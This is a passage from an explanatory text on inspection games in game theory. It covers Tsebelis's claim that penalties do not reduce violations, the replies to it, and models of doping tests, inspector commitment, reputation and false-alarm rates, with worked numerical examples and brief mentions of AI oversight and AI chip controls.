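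Suppose the police lose 1 whenever they patrol and gain 20 when they catch a speeder. They are indifferent about patrolling when one driver in twenty speeds. A driver gains 1 by speeding when there is no patrol and loses 9 when there is one, so the driver is indifferent about speeding when the police patrol one time in ten. If a larger fine raises the driver's loss from 9 to 19, the police need to patrol only one time in twenty. One driver in twenty still speeds, because that rate depends only on what the police gain and lose.

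Tsebelis proved from this that a higher penalty leaves the rate of violation unchanged and reduces the rate of enforcement. He proved the same for policies that reward people for obeying the law. If fewer drivers speed when the fine goes up, the police will notice and patrol less. The belief that higher penalties reduce violations treats the police like the weather, with a fixed chance of appearing. He called this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who assumes that he is alone on his island until he finds a footprint. He concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the payoffs of the enforcers.

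The table applies his claim to the running example by raising only the penalty. The false alarm rate in the fixed-test game is 0.01.

| Penalty b | Fixed test: probability of testing | Fixed test: q | Chosen threshold: α0 | Chosen threshold: detection | Chosen threshold: q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.13% | 0.51% | 67% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 67% | 0.13% | 0.135% | 50% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 44% | 0.13% | 0.030% | 33% | 0.031% |
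| 9 | 13% | 0.13% | 0.0009% | 10% | 0.0024% |

In the fixed-test game, the inspector responds to a heavier penalty by testing less often, as Tsebelis predicted, and violations stay at 0.13%. In the threshold game, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 cuts violations by a factor of about 47.

The inspector relaxes in both games. With a fixed test, it does so by testing less. An alarm is 75 times as probable after a violation as after compliance whatever the penalty, so the violation rate at which testing breaks even does not change. With a free choice of threshold, the inspector relaxes by demanding stronger evidence. When b is 9, the threshold rises to about 4.28, where a reading is about 4,200 times as probable under a violation as under compliance. If violations occurred in 0.11% of cases, the inspector would lower the threshold, detect more than 10% of violations, and deter everyone. It keeps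 the high threshold only if violations are much rarer.

The penalty matters when some readings are stronger evidence than others and the inspector can choose how strong the evidence must be. A continuous choice of α isn't enough. If the readings carry no information, so that β = 1 − α, the inspector can still choose any α between 0 and 1, but each increase in α raises the detection probability 1 − β by the same amount, and the likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere. Avenhaus and Zamir's solution for this case gives odds of violation of e/(c − a), whatever the penalty. In the running example, q would be about 9%, and a heavier penalty would only reduce the number of alarms.

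This game's result also depends on testing being free. Suppose each test costs the inspector 0.001, a fiftieth of the cost of a false alarm. Testing everyone is then no longer worthwhile when violations are as rare as 0.11%, so the inspector tests only some cases. Its best threshold and the violation rate at which testing breaks even depend only on its own payoffs and the quality of the test. With these numbers, the inspectee violates about 0.38% of the time for every penalty above roughly 0.5. Raising the penalty b from 1 to 9 only cuts the share of cases tested from about 76% to about 15%. Tsebelis's result therefore holds again once the inspector can save money by not testing, as when it pays for each visit. The threshold game better suits an inspector whose readings arrive anyway, or whose budget is already committed, as Avenhaus and Krieger say of the IAEA.

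### The replies to Tsebelis

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the penalty matters when the policy-maker moves first. They also showed that when both parties move at once, the claim that the penalty doesn't matter holds only if the policy options are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough.

Suppose that the inspector may use only the thresholds 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72 from the earlier table for δ = 3. It then mixes between two neighbouring thresholds, and the break-even violation rate q depends on the average steepness of the curve between them. With d = 1, q is about 0.31% for any penalty between about 0.33 and 1.16. Within that range, changing the penalty does not change q, as Tsebelis argued. When the penalty passes 1.16, the inspector switches to the next pair of thresholds and q drops to about 0.04%, where it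 stays until the penalty reaches about 3.2. As the inspector gets more thresholds to choose from, the steps become smaller and finally merge into the smooth decline of the threshold game. The fixed-test game also has a step: with d = 9, raising b from 1 to 4 makes the test strong enough to deter, and q falls from 100% to 0.13%.

Tsebelis had defended his claim against the objection that real criminals and police have more than two options each. His proof has one linear equation for each option of one player, with the probabilities of the other player's options as the unknowns, so both players must have finitely many options. An inspector choosing a threshold has infinitely many options and uses only one in equilibrium.

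Tsebelis also argued that the result survives when the police move first. If they patrolled more than in equilibrium, nobody would speed, and they would want to patrol less. But police who are free to patrol less have not committed themselves, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's argument requires a first move that the policy-maker cannot take back. In Tsebelis's other sequential example, one country decides whether to break a rule, and a second then decides whether to impose sanctions. If the second country sees a violation before deciding, it will impose sanctions, since Tsebelis assumes that enforcers prefer to punish actual violations. A country that would rather comply than violate and be punished will then always comply, which contradicts his formula for the rate of violation.

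Chiarini and Marzano object that a penalty often changes the enforcer's payoffs too. In their tax game, the revenue agency keeps the fine. If the tax due is 100, an audit costs 10 and the fine equals the tax, auditing an evader brings in 200, so the agency breaks even when 5% of taxpayers evade. If the fine is three times the tax, auditing an evader brings in 400 and evasion falls to 2.5%. Avenhaus's tram game works the same way, because the share of passengers without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. The objection is sound for enforcers who profit from penalties, but treaty inspectors usually don't. If a heavier sanction made detecting a violation more awkward for the inspector, the value of a would rise and violations would increase. In the running example, raising a from 0.5 to 0.75 would double the odds of violation in the fixed-test game.

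Researchers also disagreed about whether a single encounter between two players was the right model. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, William Bianco argued for a repeated game. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, modelled three players: a briber, an official who may or may not return the favour, and an inspector. He found an equilibrium in which a heavier penalty on the official for returning favours reduces completed bribery, but a heavier penalty on the briber increases it.

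The second effect arises because the inspector gains most by catching a completed bribe. A heavier penalty on the briber doesn't change the rate of inspection, which depends on the official's own payoffs, so bribing remains worthwhile only if officials return the favour more often. Suppose that inspecting brings the inspector a net gain of 10 from a completed bribe and 2 from a bribe without a favour in return, and a loss of 1 when there is no bribe. If officials return the favour for half of all bribes, the inspector breaks even when 14.3% of clients offer bribes, and 7.1% of all encounters end in a completed bribe. If officials return it for 80% of bribes, the inspector breaks even when 10.6% of clients offer them, and 8.5% of encounters end in a completed bribe. The heavier penalty therefore leads to fewer offers but more completed bribes.

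As empirical support, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences in which Daniel Nagin found insufficient evidence that penalties deter. This supports Tsebelis's argument only weakly, because insufficient evidence of an effect does not show that there is none.

### Free tests that make mistakes

Tsebelis assumed that inspection is costly and that the police make no errors. *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* (Kirstein 2009) instead models a doping test that is free but sometimes gives the wrong result. An official sees the result before deciding whether to punish the athlete, and gains from a correct punishment but loses from a wrong one. These amounts play the same part as c − a and e. Full compliance is still impossible, because an official who was sure that the athlete was clean would ignore a positive result, and the athlete could then dope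 without being punished.

Kirstein finds three equilibria. They are listed below for a test that wrongly flags 1% of clean athletes and detects 75% of doped ones, an official who gains ten times as much from a correct punishment as he loses from a wrong one, and a penalty twice the benefit of doping.

| Kirstein's name | Share of positive results punished | Share of negative results punished | Share of athletes who dope |
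|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 68% | 0% | 0.13% |
| Draconian | 100% | 32% | 28% |
| Tyrannic | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lenient equilibrium has the same odds of violation as the fixed-test game. A heavier penalty does not change the share of athletes who dope in any of the three, and Kirstein contrasts this with the standard economic theory of crime, in which a large enough fine deters. But the official in his model learns only whether the test was positive or negative. If the laboratory reported a concentration and the official chose the threshold, heavier penalties would reduce doping as they do in the threshold game.

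A better test increases compliance in the lenient equilibrium and reduces it in the draconian one. In the draconian equilibrium, the official punishes some athletes who tested negative, and will do so only if a negative result leaves enough suspicion of doping. A better test makes a negative result stronger evidence of innocence, so enough suspicion remains only if more athletes dope. If the test in the example detected 90% of doping instead of 75%, the share of athletes who dope would rise from 28% to about 50%.

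The draconian and tyrannic equilibria exist because there is no follow-up inspection. Kirstein's official imposes the full penalty at once. A wrongly punished athlete loses more than a rightly punished one, who at least benefited from doping, so in the terms used here f is greater than b. If the official punishes everybody, an athlete therefore does better by doping. When a follow-up clears the honest, f is smaller than b and constant alarms deter violation. If the test is also good enough to deter when used every time, only the lenient equilibrium is left. Avenhaus and Zamir found a similar equilibrium in the version of their game in which an alarm hurts an honest operator as much as a guilty one. In this additional equilibrium, which they call "open conflict", the operator always diverts material and the inspector always raises an alarm.

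Kirstein warns that even very small error rates may sharply reduce compliance. That is true if the parties end up in the draconian or tyrannic equilibrium, but in the lenient one, compliance approaches 100% as the false alarm rate approaches zero.

### When the inspectee also works on the evidence

In the games so far, a violator can choose the least visible method, but concealment takes no effort. *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond*, an unpublished draft by Liu (2018), changes this. Innocent and guilty inspectees can both spend effort on making the evidence look innocent, but the innocent need less effort to do so. The inspector sees noisy evidence and convicts if it is suspicious enough, without having committed to a cut-off in advance. It weighs convicting the guilty against acquitting the innocent, and gives more weight to acquitting the innocent.

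Liu finds that an inspector that begins to care more about convicting the guilty convicts more readily in what he calls the regular equilibrium, where the guilty will probably be convicted and the innocent will probably go free. In what he calls a benign equilibrium, where both will probably go free, the cut-off can become more lenient instead.

This happens because effort depends on the cut-off. The inspector sets the cut-off where the likelihood ratio of the evidence, innocent to guilty, equals the weight it gives to convicting the guilty. As a strict cut-off becomes more lenient, this ratio at first falls, as in an ordinary test. But when the cut-off is very lenient, neither the innocent nor the guilty have much reason to make an effort, so the two look alike and the ratio rises back towards 1. An inspector that gives more weight to convicting the guilty needs a higher ratio. It can get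 one by being stricter where the ratio is falling, but must be more lenient where the ratio is rising.

Guilt is a fixed trait in this model, not a choice, so the model has no rate of violation and cannot show whether penalties deter. It does show that δ, the visibility of a violation, can depend on the inspector's rule as well as on the test. That affects the result about penalties in the threshold game, because a heavier penalty gives a violator more reason to put effort into concealment. Suppose that raising b from 1 to 9 also led violators to conceal their violations better, so that δ fell from 3 to 2. The likelihood ratio at the threshold would then be about 96 instead of 4,200, and q would be about 0.10%, almost exactly what it was before the penalty went up.

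## When the inspector announces its rule and is bound to it

An inspector that cannot bind itself must accept some violations, because if there were none, it would stop raising alarms. Maschler saw that it could do better by announcing its strategy in advance. The inspectee cannot respond with its own announcement, because it has already promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to break that promise. Economists call a game in which one party commits first a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied competing firms that choose their output one after the other.

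### Solving the game backwards

The inspector announces a false alarm rate α and is bound to it. The inspectee learns α and then decides whether to violate, and how. One solves such a game by starting with the inspectee's decision and working back to the announcement.

The inspectee violates if α is below the crossing point α0 and complies if α is above it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that the inspector should announce α0 itself, where the deterrence condition holds with equality. The inspector finds α0 by comparing its own payoffs for each rate it might announce. The payoffs in the running example are as follows.

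| Announced α | Inspectee's response | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Violates | −1 |
| 0.1% | Violates | −0.77 |
| Just below 0.135% | Violates | −0.75 |
| 0.135% (α0) | Complies | −0.00007 |
| 1% | Complies | −0.0005 |
| 5% | Complies | −0.0025 |
| 100% | Complies | −0.05 |

Below α0, the inspector gains a little by raising α because it catches more violations. At α0, the violations stop and the inspector's payoff jumps. Above α0, each increase only adds false alarms.

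The table assumes that the inspectee complies at exactly α0, where it is indifferent. Avenhaus and Zamir leave the inspector's payoff undefined there, because an indifferent inspectee could respond with any mixture of violating and complying. If the inspectee violated some of the time at α0, the inspector would prefer to announce a slightly higher rate, which gives the inspectee a strict reason to comply. But a rate even closer to α0 would always be better, so the inspector would have no best announcement and the game would have no equilibrium. The inspectee therefore complies at α0 in equilibrium. Von Stengel credits this argument to *Inspector leadership with incomplete information* (Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir, 1991). Maschler had simply assumed that an indifferent inspectee does what suits the inspector, and had noted that without this assumption the inspector could still get arbitrarily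 close to the same payoff.

In practice an inspector would announce a slightly higher false alarm rate rather than rely on an indifferent inspectee to comply. At a rate of 0.15% instead of 0.135%, the inspector in the running example detects 51.3% of violations. The inspectee's expected payoff is then about −0.026 from violating and about −0.00015 from complying. The change lowers the inspector's expected payoff by less than 0.00001 per case.

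### What commitment is worth

The next table compares the two versions of the running example. In both, the inspector always tests and can choose any threshold.

| | Inspector not bound | Inspector bound |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| Detection probability | 50% | 50% |
| Share of inspectees that violate | 0.11% | 0 |
| Inspector's loss from violations | 0.00083 | 0 |
| Inspector's loss from false alarms | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
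| Inspector's payoff | −0.0009 | −0.00007 |
| Inspectee's payoff | −0.000135 | −0.000135 |

Commitment cuts the inspector's loss by a factor of about 13, with the same test and threshold. At α0 the inspector's payoff is −0.00007 when the inspectee complies and −0.75 when it violates. Without commitment, its expected payoff averages the two, with a 0.11% probability of violation. Commitment reduces that probability to zero, though the loss from false alarms rises very slightly because a few more inspectees comply.

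The inspectee's average payoff is −fα0 whether or not the inspector commits. Without commitment, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying, so its average payoff equals the payoff from complying.

Commitment helps the inspector more when the test is weak. With δ = 2, the inspector's payoff is about −0.0111 without commitment and −0.0011 with it. This gain is about twelve times as large as the gain with δ = 3.

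If the threshold is fixed and the inspector controls only how often it tests, it can announce the probability of testing instead. It would test as often as it does without commitment, which is two cases in three when the false alarm rate is 1%, but nobody would violate. A heavier penalty lets a bound inspector test less or raise fewer false alarms while violations stay at zero.

Commitment does not always bring full compliance. Von Stengel shows that in the two-event version of Dresher's game, a bound inspector uses the same schedule as one without commitment, and the inspectee complies for as long as an inspection remains. One time in three, the inspector uses its only inspection on the first event, and the inspectee then violates safely at the second. If the inspector loses half as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one, its average loss is 1/3, compared with 2/3 without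 commitment. The bound inspector never catches a violation, because the inspectee violates only after the inspection has been used.

The result also requires that, at the announced rule, the inspector be better off when the inspectee complies, a condition von Stengel states. Tsebelis's police don't satisfy it. At a cost of 1 per patrol and a gain of 20 per speeder caught, patrolling one time in ten costs them 0.1 on average if nobody speeds and earns them 1.9 if everybody does. If they could bind themselves, these police would announce that they patrol slightly less than one time in ten, and every driver would speed. Dilmé and Garrett (2017) mention in *Residual Deterrence* that the police department of Ferguson, Missouri, concentrated on raising revenue by writing tickets. A body that gains from catching violators should therefore not set the rule.

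### The temptation to stop

*Inspector Leadership* studies games in which the inspector announces its strategy "in advance and in a credible way". Credibility is difficult because, once the rule deters violations, every follow-up inspection costs money, interrupts an honest inspectee and finds nothing. Against an inspectee with a gain of 9, a bound inspector makes about 430 of these inspections for every 10,000 tests. A budget reviewer could reasonably ask why the programme should continue.

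*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) opens with a case of this kind. In the early 2000s the US Federal Aviation Administration began to rely more on aircraft manufacturers to certify their own planes, to save money. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation attributed them largely to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA."

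In the game, an inspector that quietly stops raising alarms saves only eα0 per case, which is about 0.00007 in the running example and 0.002 when d is 9. If the inspectee found out, it would violate every time, and the inspector would lose 1 per case. The inspector is tempted to stop because the inspectee might not find out, at least for a while.

An inspector can make stopping harder or less attractive in several ways.

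A fixed budget reduces the inspector's loss from each false alarm. If follow-up staff are paid for the year and cannot be given other work, a false alarm only damages the inspector's credibility and causes friction with an honest inspectee. If this lowers e from 0.05 to 0.01, the violation rate falls from about 0.11% to 0.02% even when the inspector is not bound, because the odds of violation are proportional to e. But this requires that the budget cannot be used for anything else. Dilmé and Garrett point out that a regulator that isn't inspecting can spend its time on a broad range of other things, and as long as it can, each inspection takes time from that work.

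A published procedure can remove the inspector's discretion. Avenhaus and Okada note that various international safeguards systems already notify inspectees of the procedure in advance. Giving this notice does not hurt an inspector that uses the best test. For rules that require random inspections, von Stengel proposes a device like a roulette wheel, with odds the inspectee can verify, and suggests that a treaty could specify such a public device. A threshold rule is easier to check because the randomness comes from measurement error, so the inspector has nothing to randomise. If both sides see the reading, as they do in Avenhaus and Okada's model, either can tell whether the rule required an alarm.

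Even so, an honest inspectee would need a long time to notice that the inspector had stopped following its rule. At a false alarm rate of 0.135%, the inspectee's readings exceed the threshold only about once in 740 tests. If it sees only the alarms, it would need about 2,200 tests without one to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the inspector is following its rule. With δ = 2, about 130 tests would be enough, because the false alarm rate α0 is higher.

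A third party can check much faster by staging violations without telling the inspector. An inspector that keeps to the rule detects half of them, so it would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time. The third party doesn't need to judge the inspector's motives or see its records, but the staged violations must be as hard to detect as real ones. Otherwise an inspector could pass the check with a threshold too lax to deter anyone. Wagner and Knoepfle recommend a related division of labour, in which one institution plans the inspections and another carries them out, combined with public records that anyone can verify.

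### Reputation and its decay

An inspector that expects to meet the same inspectees again has a further reason to keep its word. Suppose the inspectee would learn at once if the inspector stopped raising alarms, and both sides would then permanently play the equilibrium without commitment. The inspector would save about 0.00007 once and lose about 0.00083 in every later round, so it would keep to the rule unless it cared very little about the future. But this calculation assumes that the inspectee finds out.

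Wagner and Knoepfle model this difficulty. An agent can keep a product or process in compliance by making an effort, and a principal can check compliance only through costly inspections. If the agent neglects its duties, non-compliance eventually sets in and may last for some time. In the principal's best equilibrium, inspections are entirely predictable. The agent expects an inspection on a known date, so a missed one shows that the principal has become careless, and the agent stops making an effort. If the principal inspected at random, the agent could not tell whether a month without an inspection was due to chance or to the principal's neglect.

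With these predictable inspections, the agent makes full effort and reports its own failures even though the principal has made no binding commitment. A principal that could commit to random inspections would need fewer inspections. The result also requires violations that last, because an inspection on a known date can't catch someone who violates the day before and leaves no trace. For violations that leave no trace, Wagner and Knoepfle cite a theorem by Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2003) that random inspections can bring the frequency of violations close to zero without commitment if both sides are patient enough. A few violations have to remain, because the inspector proves it has been working by catching them.

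Inspectees may also learn less perfectly than these models assume. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-lived, boundedly rational offenders, so the inspector has to solve a control problem over time. Offenders' slow reactions can help or hurt the inspector. If the share of violators rises by one percentage point in the month after the inspector stops, it loses about 0.01 per case from the extra violations, roughly 150 times what it saved that month. An inspector that thinks ahead will therefore continue, but one whose managers look only at this year's accounts may stop, and the violations will appear under their successors.

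Dilmé and Garrett explain why deterrence often outlasts a period of active enforcement and then fades. They cite evidence that paper mills cut water pollution after the US Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby, and that bread manufacturers cut their mark-ups after prosecutions for price fixing.

In their model a regulator faces a new firm in each period. Each firm knows what it would gain from a violation, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator pays for every inspection and gains when it convicts a violator. It also pays a start-up cost whenever it begins inspecting after a pause, for example to hire specialists or learn about an industry. Firms see only the convictions.

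Without the start-up cost, past convictions would have no effect and every period would look like the game between drivers and police. Firms learn from a conviction that the regulator was just inspecting, and they know that a regulator that has paid to start is reluctant to stop and pay again, so violations drop. As periods pass without a conviction, firms become less sure that anyone is still inspecting. If 4% of firms violate, an active regulator would convict someone in 4% of periods, so each period without a conviction multiplies the odds that the regulator is active by 0.96. At that rate, odds of nine to one fall to about six to one after ten such periods. As the odds fall, violations rise to a baseline at which an inactive regulator finds it worthwhile to start again, and they stay there until the next conviction.

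The baseline rate is

(k + (1 − r)S)/(y − rS)

where k is the cost of one inspection, S the start-up cost, y the gain from a conviction and r the factor by which the regulator discounts the next period. With k = 1, y = 20 and no start-up cost, the rate is 5%, as in the game between drivers and police. With S = 5 and r = 0.95, it is about 8.2%. A higher start-up cost makes deterrence last longer after a conviction but also raises the baseline. Dilmé and Garrett show that when periods are short enough, a lower start-up cost reduces violations in the long run, so long spells of deterrence after each conviction can be a sign of a cumbersome regulator.

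In this model, publishing every inspection can increase violations. If firms know that the regulator did not inspect in the last period, the violation rate has to rise to (k + S)/y, or 30% in the example, before the regulator will start inspecting. If only convictions are public, a regulator that has started can continue unnoticed, which makes starting more attractive and lowers the rate needed. Wagner and Knoepfle's case for public records is consistent with this because their inspector values compliance and loses it if the agent sees a missed inspection. Dilmé and Garrett's regulator values convictions, so firms learn from public records when it is safe to violate, but the records give the regulator no reason to inspect.

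Dilmé and Garrett also consider a regulator that cares only about preventing violations. Its inspections can be worthwhile because a conviction deters firms for a while. In another equilibrium, which they call a "crime wave", every firm violates, convictions change nobody's expectations, and the regulator never inspects because it would gain nothing. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what firms expect a conviction to mean, so a new regulator cannot count on starting with a reputation.

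Their model has no false alarms. In a game with false alarms, an honest inspectee who triggers one and then receives a follow-up inspection learns that the inspector still acts on its readings. The follow-up therefore helps maintain the inspector's reputation even though it finds no violation. With a very good test, false alarms are so rare that the inspector has to maintain its reputation in another way, such as through staged violations.

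### When the inspectee cannot see the rule, doubts it or has unknown gains

Leadership requires the inspectee to see that the inspector is bound to its announced threshold. If the inspector can change the threshold in secret, the announcement has no effect, and the two sides return to the equilibrium without commitment.

The inspectee may also doubt that the inspector will keep its word. Suppose it thinks that the inspector will apply the announced rule with probability p and otherwise do nothing. For the inspectee, this is the same as facing a test that is used with probability p, so it complies only if p is at least the equilibrium probability of testing in the fixed-test game. At α0 this minimum is 1, so any doubt leads the inspectee to violate. In the running example, a rule with a false alarm rate of 1% deters an inspectee who thinks the inspector is at least 67% likely to keep it, and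 a rate of 5% lowers this requirement to 55%. No threshold deters an inspectee who puts the chance below one half. An inspector can therefore make up for some of the doubt by announcing a stricter rule, but a stricter rule causes more false alarms and so increases the temptation to abandon it.

A mistake about the inspectee's payoffs does similar damage. Suppose the inspector in the running example announces a false alarm rate of 0.135% because it believes that d is 1. If d is really 1.1, violating is worth 0.05 to the inspectee, so it violates every time and the inspector gets −0.75 instead of −0.00007. Announcing a higher rate gives a margin of safety. A rate of 1% deters every inspectee with a gain of up to about 3, and the inspector loses only 0.0005 per case. With d = 1, a bound inspector does better than an unbound one at any false alarm rate between α0 and about 1.8%.

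Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir (1991) study inspector leadership under incomplete information, meaning that a player doesn't know another's payoffs. In a version of the running example, most inspectees have d = 1, a few have d = 9, and the inspector cannot tell them apart. A false alarm rate of 4.3% deters all of them and gives the inspector an average loss of 0.0022 per case. If one inspectee in a thousand has the high gain, the inspector does better to announce 0.135%. All the high-gain inspectees then violate, the inspector catches half of them, and its average loss is about 0.0008. Once their share passes roughly one in 350, the inspector does better to announce 4.3% and deter everyone.

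Full compliance is therefore not always the inspector's best outcome, even when everyone sees and believes its commitment.

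## Why successful deterrence makes most alarms false

The predictive value of an alarm depends on how many inspectees violate, which in turn depends on whether the inspector is bound to its rule. In the running example, the predictive value is about 9% for an unbound inspector with a fixed test, about 29% for an unbound inspector that chooses its threshold, and zero for a bound inspector that deters everyone.

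### An inspector that decides only whether to test

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. The odds that an alarm is real are the odds of a violation before the test, multiplied by (1 − β)/α. In the fixed-test game, the odds before the test are eα/[(c − a)(1 − β)]. Multiplying the two cancels both error rates:

odds that an alarm is real = e/(c − a)

In the running example this is 0.05/0.5, or one to ten, so one alarm in eleven is real.

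The error rates cancel because an unbound inspector tests only while the expected gain from real alarms at least equals the expected loss from false ones. The inspector loses e on a false alarm and saves c − a on a real one, so in this example one real alarm offsets ten false ones.

A better test therefore reduces violations but does not make alarms more reliable. About 1,330 inspectees in a million violate when δ = 3 and the false alarm rate is 1%, compared with about 120 when δ = 4 and the false alarm rate is 0.1%. In both cases 10 out of 11 alarms are false, so a manager who judged the new test by the share of alarms that were real would see no improvement.

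Kirstein finds the same for doping tests. In his lenient equilibrium, the official's belief after a positive result doesn't depend on the accuracy of the test. With the numbers used earlier, ten out of eleven positive results come from clean athletes. Kirstein attributes the constant belief to the official's choice of how often to punish, but that choice doesn't enter the formula for the belief. The belief stays constant because the share of athletes who dope adjusts.

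The penalty appears in neither this formula nor the formula for q in this game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same for AI oversight. In its game between a "solver" and an auditor, the probability that the solver behaves as intended depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

The cancellation holds only if tests are free. If each test costs the inspector 0.001, the benefit from real alarms must cover the cost of the tests as well as the false alarms, so violations must be more common before testing is worthwhile. The predictive value is then about 23% for the weaker test above and about 68% for the better one. Better equipment would therefore make a larger share of alarms real when the inspector pays for each test.

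### An inspector that chooses its threshold

If the inspector can choose its threshold, the odds e/(c − a) apply only to a reading exactly at the threshold. Higher readings are stronger evidence of tampering. In the running example, a reading of 3 is just high enough to set off an alarm. Alarms at that reading are real 9% of the time, while alarms at a reading of 4 are real about two-thirds of the time. About 29% of all alarms are real.

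The next table varies the penalty b and gives the results for a million checks.

| Penalty b | Violations | Real alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,040 | 2,690 | 5,090 | 35% |
| 1 | 1,110 | 555 | 1,350 | 29% |
| 2 | 305 | 102 | 301 | 25% |
| 9 | 24 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 20% |

Heavier penalties make alarms much rarer and somewhat less reliable. The inspector sets a higher threshold when the penalty is heavier, and readings that pass a higher threshold tend to lie closer to it, so the average alarm becomes more like an alarm at the threshold. The predictive value falls slowly toward 9% as the penalty grows, and is still about 17% at a penalty of 100.

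Avenhaus and Zamir found the same pattern in their numerical results for a plant with two accounting periods. As they raised the penalty from 0.4 to 6, the probability of diversion fell from 87% to 41%. They remark that a larger proportion of the alarms is then false. By their figures, that proportion rises from about 8% to 13%, so most alarms in their example are still real.

The difference from the running example comes from the inspector's payoffs. Their inspector loses 0.8 from any alarm, real or false, and 1 from an undetected diversion, so it raises an alarm only when it is about 80% sure. Raising the loss from an alarm from 0.1 to 0.9, at a penalty of 1.2, hardly changed the two error rates but cut the share of false alarms from 81% to about 5%. So with an unbound inspector, most alarms are not always false. They are when the inspector loses much less from a false alarm than it saves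 by detecting a violation, as one would expect where an undetected violation is a disaster.

In the table, violations approach zero as the penalty rises. This result depends on the normal distribution, under which a high enough reading can be evidence of any strength. Suppose even the most suspicious reading were only 1,000 times as probable under a violation as under compliance. With a cutoff of one to ten, no reading would justify an alarm once the prior odds of a violation fell below one to 10,000, so violations could not settle below that level. Friedman and Wickelgren (2006), in *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence*, reach a similar result for criminal trials. When jurors reason by Bayes' rule from imperfect evidence, convictions become hard to obtain if crime is very rare. This sets a minimum crime rate, which better evidence can lower but heavier penalties cannot.

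### A bound inspector and the inspectees it cannot deter

If the inspector is bound to its rule and deters everyone, q is zero and every alarm is false. At a false alarm rate of 0.135%, 100,000 checks produce about 135 alarms, and each follow-up inspection finds a benign fault or nothing. These alarms occur even when the equipment works as designed, because the inspector needs a threshold that would catch half of all violators to deter violations, and some honest readings cross it.

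In practice, some inspectees will violate under any rule the inspector would be willing to announce. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses controls built into AI chips, argues that the actors most likely to misuse chips are also the least likely to respond to sanctions. But it says location checks could deter legitimate recipients from reselling their chips. Other violations are unintentional. Avenhaus mentions passengers who own a monthly ticket but have left it at home.

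The following table shows how the meaning of an alarm changes with the share of such inspectees. The false alarm rate is 0.135% and the detection probability is 50% in every row.

| Share that violates | Violations in 100,000 checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 134 | 79% |
| 0.11% | 110 | 55 | 135 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 5 | 135 | 3.6% |
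| 0 | 0 | 0 | 135 | 0% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because nearly everyone is honest in every row, but the number of real alarms does change. Real and false alarms are equally common when about one inspectee in 370 violates, and below that rate most alarms are false. The second row also describes the unbound inspector of the running example, so someone who saw only the alarms could not tell whether a bound inspector faced a few inspectees it could not deter or an unbound inspector faced ordinary ones.

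A better test makes a bound inspector's alarms more reliable. With δ = 4, the inspector can deter at a false alarm rate of about 0.003%. If ten inspectees in 100,000 still violate, it gets about 5 real alarms and 3 false ones, and the predictive value rises from 3.6% to about 61%. An unbound inspector doesn't get this benefit from a fixed free test, because its violators respond to the test.

An inspector may announce a false alarm rate of 1% as a margin of safety, in case it has underestimated the inspectee's gain. It then gets about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

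### Judging a programme by its hit rate

An auditor deciding whether an inspection programme is worth its budget may look at its hit rate, the share of alarms or checks that turn up a violation. In the last table the hit rate is highest in the first row, where the inspector misses 500 violations, and lowest in the last row, where no violations occur. Ranking the four programmes by hit rate would therefore put them in exactly the wrong order.

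Munich's city treasurer made this kind of complaint, that ticket inspectors recovered only about half of their cost. With the earlier fare of 3 and fine of 60, the company in Avenhaus's model checks one passenger in twenty. If each check costs 3, inspection costs 0.15 per passenger. If 5% of passengers have no ticket, fines bring in 0.15 per passenger and cover the cost exactly. If only 2.5% have no ticket, fines cover half of it.

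In the second case the company is no worse off, because fare dodgers pay as much on average in fines as other passengers pay in fares. The company takes in 3 per passenger and keeps 2.85 after the cost of the checks, whether 5%, 2.5% or none of the passengers travel without a ticket. If the company committed to checking slightly more often, everybody would buy a ticket and the inspectors would collect no fines, but the company would still keep about 2.85. Without any checks, it would save 0.15 per passenger and lose the fares. The treasurer should have compared the cost of the inspectors with the revenue the company would lose without inspections, not with the fines.

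But he may still have been right that something was wrong. Avenhaus reports that the rate of checking in Munich was close to the equilibrium, and he looks for the explanation in how the inspectors worked. Habitual fare dodgers often recognised them in time, and the inspectors took too little account of differences in when, how often and how long people travel. Suppose that 5% of passengers have no ticket but half of them see the inspectors coming and get off. Each fare dodger then pays only 1.5 on average, and the company keeps about 2.78 per passenger. But the fines still cover half the cost, so the treasurer's figure is the same as it would be if fewer people dodged the fare and the inspectors caught them more often.

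### Raising the threshold because alarms are "always false"

Staff who have followed up a hundred alarms without finding a violation will want a higher threshold. An analyst can make the staff's case look rigorous by treating the violation rate as fixed. Suppose the inspector in the running example is bound to a threshold of 3, and ten inspectees in 100,000 violate regardless. The analyst estimates the violation rate as 0.01% and finds that a threshold of about 3.8 minimizes expected loss at that rate. False alarms fall from 135 to about 7 per 100,000 checks, and detection falls from 50% to 21%. The analyst expects the inspector's total loss to fall from about 14.3 to 9.3.

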